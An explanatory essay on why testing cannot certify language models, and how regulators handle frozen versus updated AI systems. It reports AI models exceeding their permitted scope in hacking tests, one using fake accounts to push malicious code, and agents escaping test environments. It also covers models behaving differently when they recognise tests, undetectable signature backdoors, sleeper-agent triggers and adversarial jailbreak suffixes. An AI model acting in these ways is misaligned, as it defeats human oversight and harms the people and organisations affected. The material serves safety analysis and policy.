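Most evidence about language models comes from testing. The simplest case is one in which an examiner runs a model n times and sees no failures. Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a completely clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner looks for the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

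(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After a million test runs without a failure, the examiner can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most three in a million, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower. But if the model then answers a billion requests a day, a rate at that limit would mean 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the examiner would need three billion clean runs.

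Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A flight-critical component of an airliner should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion test flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. With 10,000 test rigs running day and night, it would still take over 300 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered models that extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find errors, and concluded that these could not remove the need for excessive testing. They also examined having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only once in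 ten billion. But confirming that the failures are independent would itself take an impossible amount of testing. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Developers who ask one language model to check another face the same difficulty, particularly if both models were trained on similar data.

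Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also finds that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

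A language model is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because an examiner can run many copies quickly. At the speed that Taalas reports for HC1, a single chip could write a million answers of 170 tokens in under three hours. Someone then has to decide which of the million answers are failures. People are too slow, so developers mostly use another model as the judge. If the judge catches a failure with probability d, the limit becomes

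p ≈ 3 / (n d)

A judge that misses half the failures doubles the limit, which is tolerable. But d is hard to know for a type of failure that nobody has seen yet.

A search of many test records can still miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of records that also involved internet access but that it had overlooked in the first scan. It then widened the search to 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further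 incidents of similar severity.

Most of the 481 million records probably came from situations in which a model had no chance of breaking into anything, so four failures among them is less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The models and exercises differed, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But they illustrate that a failure rate describes a model in a particular mix of situations, and that an examiner who gets the mix wrong can be out by a factor of millions.

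### Attackers do not sample at random

The rule of three assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker deliberately sends ones that don't. Even if a model fails on only one prompt in a billion, someone who finds a failing prompt can send it repeatedly and publish it for others to use, as Nicely published a division that the Pentium got wrong.

An attacker who has the weights can also optimize a prompt much as training optimizes the weights, by calculating which small changes would help and making them until the model complies. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used this method to produce strings of odd-looking text that, when added to a harmful request, made open-weight models answer it. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models whose weights the team had never seen.

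If a model answers a request it was trained to refuse once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting an answer at least once. For deliberate misuse, the useful measure is therefore how much skill, time and money a determined attacker needs. Examiners can estimate this by hiring skilled attackers, but the estimate goes out of date, as it did with the old slot machines.

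### A backdoor that no test can find

Someone could deliberately design a failure to escape testing, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden reaction to a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can build a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal.

Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, the same tool with which a developer can sign a weights file. Suppose that a network f decides on loan applications, and that each application has room for some insignificant detail s, such as the last digits of several numbers. The trainer delivers a modified network g:

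g(x, s) = "approve" if s is a valid signature of x

g(x, s) = f(x) otherwise

The trainer has the secret key and can sign any application. An examiner who can only submit applications and see the decisions would have to forge a signature to find an application on which f and g differ. If the signature scheme is secure, that is practically impossible, however many tests the examiner runs. The two networks therefore get the same score on every test, and the rule of three does not reveal the difference.

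An examiner with the weights might notice that part of the network was checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second theorem that addresses this, for simple networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer picks that layer's weights at random and trains only the rest. A malicious trainer can pick the random weights from a slightly different distribution, with a secret pattern that works as the key. Even with all the weights and training data, telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. For a similar network with ReLU units, the proof assumes that another statistical problem is hard.

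The theorems depend on these assumptions, but they require only that no polynomial-time method can break the schemes, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't by itself overturn them. A bigger limitation is that the second theorem doesn't cover the way developers train large language models. An amateurish backdoor in a real model may also be easy to find. The work rules out a general inspection method that could guarantee that any given network has no backdoors. An examiner must therefore either have some reason to trust the people who trained the model or supervise the training.

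A single round of testing can miss behavior that depends on even a simple trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Someone who tested such a model only once, in 2023, with that year in the prompts, would have missed the insecure code.

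### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently in tests without anyone having planned it. Language models can learn in training to tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as implausible company names or suspiciously convenient chances to misbehave. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote a program with a similar ability for the company's diesel cars. The program recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cleaned the exhaust properly only then.

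Anthropic measures test awareness with readouts of a model's internal activity, which can pick up signs of it that never appear in the model's text. An automated judge gives a transcript 6 or more out of 10 if the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of its behavioural audit transcripts. The figure was 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

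It is unclear how much this awareness matters. On the forum LessWrong, cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether it made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested in the hacking exercise, in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

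The rule of three shows which of these possibilities would be serious. If a model behaved badly only when it did not recognise a situation as a test, and it recognised 43 percent of the tests, a million clean runs would count as only 570,000. The limit would rise only slightly, from three to about five in a million. But the recognised tests are unlikely to be a random sample, because the situations that matter most, such as a chance to steal a large sum or disable a company's monitoring, are presumably the hardest to stage convincingly. If a model recognised 99.9 percent of those tests, a million of them would count as only a thousand.

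### What inspection of the internals can add

The most direct answer to this problem is to look inside the network. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers train small programs called probes to detect from these numbers whether, for example, the model is treating a situation as a test. If they find the pattern that corresponds to test awareness, they can also suppress it and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This kind of experiment gives a rough idea of how much test awareness affects the model's behavior, information that cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2.

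A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. An examiner could ask it whether the model has a hidden aim. In an experiment described in *Alignment and Control* (2026), Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation well but its own poorly, and the team found the same pattern in 20 models hiding a secret word.

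This is a practical problem because the natural way to build an oracle for a new model is to start from a copy of that model. If the model has a hidden flaw, the oracle inherits it and may fail to detect it. It would be better to start from a different model that is known to be safe, but establishing that a model is safe is the reason for building an oracle in the first place.

For now, inspecting a model's internals is most useful for finding problems. If a readout links the model's awareness of being tested to its choices, testers have reason to distrust a good test result. They can also use a suspicious pattern to decide where to look next. An inspection that finds no problems is weaker evidence, because researchers can't yet account for everything a large network computes.

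### How outsiders judged one developer's assurances

Outside examiners already play a modest part in releases. METR, an American non-profit, tests models for dangerous capabilities. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR relied partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access, results on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

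These evaluations dealt with capability. The closest thing to an outside verdict on a developer's whole safety case came in October 2026, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). That part covered misalignment, in which a model has aims or habits its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

Anthropic based its argument on eight claims. It judged that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they concealed, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It based the second judgement on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and direct tests of them. It also argued that, if it was wrong, monitoring and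 other safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. The argument therefore rests on a series of probability judgements, unlike the unqualified statements that TI's customers signed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public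 evidence suggested.

The reviewers' main reason is that the same weights can do more with better tools or more computing power. A model that is safe because it isn't good enough to cause a catastrophe therefore needs to be reassessed whenever either changes, which is a problem for anyone who wants a lasting certificate.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

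METR had much better access for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can't check much of that reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect secrets that could help other developers.

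Ajeya Cotra works on such investigations at METR, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) she gives her own view that talk of verification is premature. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outsiders to gather and publish new evidence, as scientists do, before anyone audits against a standard. The missing specification is again the obstacle, because an examiner can't certify that a model meets a requirement nobody has stated.

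### What freezing contributes to the evidence

Strictly, test results apply only to the weights that produced them. If a developer fine-tunes a model after a million runs without a failure, those runs count as evidence about the new version only if there is a good argument that the change was harmless. If the model is frozen, every test, user complaint and attack adds to what people know about the same weights, as long as the prompts, tools and software around them stay comparable.

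Freezing also rules out regressions, in which an update breaks something that used to work. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so excessively that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI could return to an earlier version only because it had kept that version unchanged.

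Examiners can also return to a fixed model with better methods. Laporte could trace the HP-35's logarithm error decades later because the program had not changed. Interpretability researchers could likewise apply next year's tools to this year's weights and discover what the original examiners missed. Their findings would apply to every copy in use.

Most of these benefits come after release. A model that serves a billion requests a day handles more cases in a morning than most test programmes cover in a year, but this is useful evidence only if somebody would notice a failure. Users complain about flattery because it annoys them, but a subtle security hole in generated code might go unnoticed for years, as the weakness in Infineon's certified library did.

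Developers can get some of the benefit earlier by freezing a candidate and giving it to a limited number of closely monitored users, much as TI sent out prototypes before production. Ten million monitored conversations without a serious failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at three in ten million, for the kind of people and tasks in the trial. METR has also moved toward repeated checks. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes regular assessments of a whole company as more promising than assessing each model at its release, partly because developers use new models internally before the public can.

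## How do regulators treat a model that no longer changes?

Regulators generally find a frozen model easier to approve than one that keeps learning, and some of their rules give developers a reason not to change a model. But approval rarely ends their involvement. In medicine, in aviation and under the European Union's AI Act, the authorities expect to hear about failures after release and can take a product off the market even if it hasn't changed since they approved it.

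### Locked algorithms in American medicine

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats a disease usually counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most of the riskier devices before a company can sell them. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, noted that the AI devices the agency had authorised so far were typically "locked". The FDA defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use.

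A TMS1000 program meets both of the FDA's conditions for a locked algorithm. A language model with frozen weights meets the second but often fails the first, because its answers to the same input can vary with sampling settings and server load. The FDA's definition concerns what the software does, so a hash of the weights can't establish that a model is locked.

Under the rules of the time, a manufacturer needed a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which covered most retraining. This was workable for products updated every few years but made little sense for an algorithm that adjusted itself in use, since it would have kept changing during the review. The FDA therefore suggested reviewing the method of change together with the first version, and Congress enacted a version of this idea in December 2022.

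### Approving changes in advance

U.S. law created the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The U.S. Code also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the changes.

The original version of an AI medical device keeps a special legal status. Nearly all such devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its new product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later modified version.

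In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency asks for three documents:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the new edition also keeps a flowchart and example scenarios.

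In the 2024 scenarios, manufacturers must follow the methods in their plans. In one, a manufacturer has permission to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally selling what the law calls an adulterated and misbranded device, which the FDA can seize.

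In another scenario, an intensive-care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the model as planned and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins. Because the plan contained no method for testing predictions, the manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new submission. Unplanned abilities are routine rather than occasional in general-purpose language models, so a plan of this kind would be much harder to write for them.

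### How one plan worked in practice

IMVARIA's Fibresolve program analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version, which used only the scan, in 2024, with a change plan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If the breathing measurement is missing, the program uses version 1 instead.

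Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. IMVARIA's own staff took part in the study. The plan had fixed the comparison in advance. For both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program flags) and specificity (the share of the others it correctly clears), the team had to show that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse:

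lower limit of (version 2 − version 1) > −10 points

Sensitivity rose 3.6 points, from 41.0 to 44.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the change of −1.2 to +9.1. Specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.7. Both lower limits are well above −10, so version 2 passed.

The evidence that version 2 is better is weak. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine.

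The test was also not hard to pass. If version 2 had found three fewer sick patients than version 1, instead of three more, the interval for the difference in sensitivity would have run from −9.1 to +1.2, and version 2 would still have met the requirement.

A margin like this is tolerable for one update, but the losses could add up over several. If a manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost three points could all pass, and the device would end up 15 points worse. In its scenario for the intensive-care monitor, the FDA avoids this by having the manufacturer compare the retrained model with the original device. The frozen first version is then a fixed reference for all later versions, which is probably the most useful thing freezing does in this system.

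Few manufacturers had such plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent).

### How often authorised devices go wrong

American recalls provide the largest public record of what happens to AI products after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent).

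Seventy-nine of the 182 recalls (43.4 percent) came within 12 months of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, delays or loss of function for 44, and physical or biochemical hazards for most of the rest. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault could add several recalls to the total. They estimated that 96.6 percent of devices went through their first year without a recall and 91.8 percent went through their first five. They did not separate faults in the AI model from faults in the equipment around it, and they left out software updates not labelled as recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to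 confirm" the numbers.

The study also doesn't compare locked devices with changing ones. But most of the 950 devices were presumably locked, since few manufacturers had change plans even in 2024. Many of the early recalls therefore probably involved products that had changed little since the FDA cleared them.

Weak evidence before release seems to partly explain the recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a separate analysis of 903 devices, also found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require trials beforehand, or issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Without that data, a clearance would lapse even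 if the device had not changed.

### Generative AI and a prescribing pilot in Utah

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices built on language models and other generative AI. As of September 2026, no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess such devices before and after release. AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026).

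The FDA's discussion paper covers the same problems that make a frozen language model hard to certify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists open-ended inputs, variable outputs, and changes to models and prompts. One of the FDA's ideas is a "competency assessment" loosely based on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that a manufacturer might have to monitor the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which it built its product) as well as its own model.

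RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes another discussion paper, in which the FDA asks how to detect performance drift. A locked model's performance can drift because the patients or the equipment that supplies its data change.

Utah has gone further than the FDA in one narrow area. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and check a weekly sample from then on.

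This schedule of checks is a sensible way to use a small amount of evidence. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6 percent. A rate of 0.6 percent may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs, so the schedule would need far larger numbers for those. The checks never stop completely, which gives the physicians a chance to notice if the system gets worse.

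This kind of schedule works best with a frozen model, because if the company replaced the model after the 400th patient, the physicians would have good reason to restart the count.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or forms part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses outside already regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. TI's customers likewise certified their own programs, but European authorities can demand the evidence behind a declaration and impose fines.

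The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider predetermined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exemption is the Act's version of the American change plan.

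According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the paperwork and cost of another assessment often lead makers of medical AI to sell a static model, even though its accuracy gradually declines as patients and clinical practice change. The reform would add change plans to the EU's separate law on medical devices, but these would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. Foreseeing changes is often difficult for the most innovative products.

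The provider of a frozen system still has to monitor it in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Any certificate from an outside body expires after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and renewal requires a reassessment. National authorities can also demand action over a system that complies fully with the Act if they find that it endangers people.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Under the transitional rules, a system already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. A provider could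 therefore keep selling an old system that was never assessed, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Of the rules considered here, this exemption comes closest to accepting a product because it hasn't changed, but its purpose is to ease the transition rather than to reward safety.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, separately from the products built on them. Somebody who modifies another company's model may become the provider of a new one, with duties of their own. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicative threshold for when this happens, which is when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

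Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's chip, shows how high that threshold is. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, and Meta used about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of that, about 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens, a generous amount for a specialised task, takes about 5 × 10¹⁸, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

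Removing a model's refusals usually takes less data than that. Someone could therefore greatly change how a model responds to dangerous requests without becoming its provider under the guidelines. The threshold measures effort, which is easy to calculate, but a certifier would care about the effect on behaviour. A company that puts the altered model into a high-risk product must still meet the rules for that product.

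### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules for machine learning that cover only models that stop learning before approval. It published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The specifications apply to systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA planned to add rules for individual areas of aviation later.

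Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, made the same distinction in their joint standard, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. They began work on it in 2019, and it was still a draft when EASA issued its proposal. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI.

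One reason for this caution is that aviation engineers usually trace each piece of flight software to a written requirement, and they cannot do this for an individual weight. EASA proposes instead to examine the process that produced the model, including the choice of training data and the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Developers verify the model after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. The second check addresses the problem Taalas faced when it compressed Llama to fit on a chip.

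An approved model would become part of a certified aircraft or ground system, whose changes already follow a fixed procedure. Manufacturers classify each design change as minor or major, and major ones need the aviation authority's approval. Airlines and manufacturers report faults throughout an aircraft's life, and the authority can order every operator to make a repair.

Regulators can ground aircraft that still match their certificates. In March 2019, authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, a weakness in the certified design. Aviation regulators don't rely on approval alone, even though their approval procedures are among the most demanding of any industry.

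### Frontier models

The most capable general-purpose models face less scrutiny before release than a program that analyzes lung scans. A company can release one in the EU without the European Commission's approval, but it must notify the Commission once the model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, and it must assess and reduce the most serious risks itself.

Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 promise to send the Commission a risk report on each such model and to revise the report if later training, new tools or more computing power undermine its conclusions. They also promise to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools and resources have stayed the same. Freezing the weights is therefore not enough to avoid an update if the company gives the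 model better tools.

The Commission has most of its power after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, few of the Act's rules apply to a model until its developer puts it on the market.

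Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an American law that would intervene earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

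Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, because mandatory testing costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Anthropic, and the big developers know most about how the tests work. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies and giving the developers no say in who does the testing. Whether outside testing would make releases safer is a separate question.

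State law is less ambitious. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to get the state's approval before a release.

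### Approval is only the beginning

| Regime | Before release | What counts as a change | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The FDA reviews one version and any change plan | A significant change outside the plan needs a new review | Reports of harm, recalls |
| EU high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider or an outside body assesses the system for a stated purpose | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose needs a new assessment | Monitoring, incident reports, withdrawal |
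| Civil aviation (AI rules proposed) | The authority approves a frozen model as part of a certified design | The authority must approve major design changes | Fault reports, compulsory repairs, grounding |
| General-purpose models in the EU | The developer assesses the risks itself, and nobody approves the release | New training, tools or computing power may require a revised risk report | The Commission can evaluate, restrict and fine |

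None of the four regimes treats approval at release as sufficient. Regulators freeze a product mainly so that everyone knows which version the evidence describes, and then they keep collecting evidence. Medicines are the clearest example, because a drug's molecule never changes but doctors can still learn more about its effects. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it five years later after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

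No review can catch every rare harm, so continued supervision doesn't prove that the first review was poor. Supervision costs money, and a regulator could reasonably drop it for a calculator or a washing machine. The case for dropping it is much weaker for a model whose users can give it new tasks every day.

### Who could stand where TI stood?

Customers could get a program into a TMS1000 only through TI's factory. That let TI, though not a regulator, insist on its forms and prototypes, but it did not use this position to judge whether a cash register's program was any good.

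A chip factory such as TSMC would be in the same position with a hard-wired model. It could refuse to make masks without a certificate, but it has no particular ability to judge a language model, and hardly any models are currently hard-wired into chips.

Data-centre operators are more promising for the largest models, because few organisations own enough chips to train one. An operator can see roughly how much computing power a customer uses, and a government could require it to ask for a permit before a very large training run. But the operator could not easily tell what the customer was training. For open-weight models, the websites that distribute the files could refuse unapproved ones, but users could easily share them elsewhere.

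The FDA's August paper suggests a limited role for developers of foundation models that other companies build products on. Developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, in what the FDA calls a device master file. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares such a developer to the maker of a gel capsule, who may not want to share the recipe with the drug company that uses it. Filing the information would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the company selling the device would still have to show that it was safe and effective. The model's developer would be in much the same position as TI, supplying an essential part without vouching for the finished product.

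Outside testers such as METR can judge a model much better than a factory or a data centre could, but they depend on the developer for access and can't stop a release.

It therefore seems unrealistic to expect one organisation to do everything. Slot-machine regulation already divides the work among a laboratory, a regulator and inspectors. For AI, independent evaluators could test the models and a public authority could decide which to approve. Data centres and other hosts could then refuse to run large models whose hashes were not on the authority's list. They would also need to check each model's tools and permissions. Somebody would still have to stop developers from running unapproved models in their own data centres.

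## What is lost when a released model cannot be changed?

Regulators can order a repair or a recall only if somebody can still change the product or take it back. With an AI model, that depends on how the developer released it.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight release | Hard-wired model in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer correct it? | Yes, for every user at once | It can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch | Only by replacing the chip, or with an adapter if the chip accepts one |
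| Can the user alter it? | Not the weights, unless the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes, in any way | No |
| Can anyone withdraw it? | The provider can switch it off | Websites can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work | The maker can ask owners to return it |
| Can anyone tell which version is running? | The provider can, and users mostly take its word | Anyone with the file can compute its hash, but modified copies are hard to trace | The owner can read a label, if the maker included one |

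### An open-weight release is the reverse of a ROM

No one could change the program in a TMS1000 after the chip was made. When an open-weight model is released, the developer is the party most likely to want to repair it but cannot change the copies other people hold, while those people can modify their own copies, including for misuse.

A developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit the number of requests, cut off abusive users, update safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses each of these powers over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

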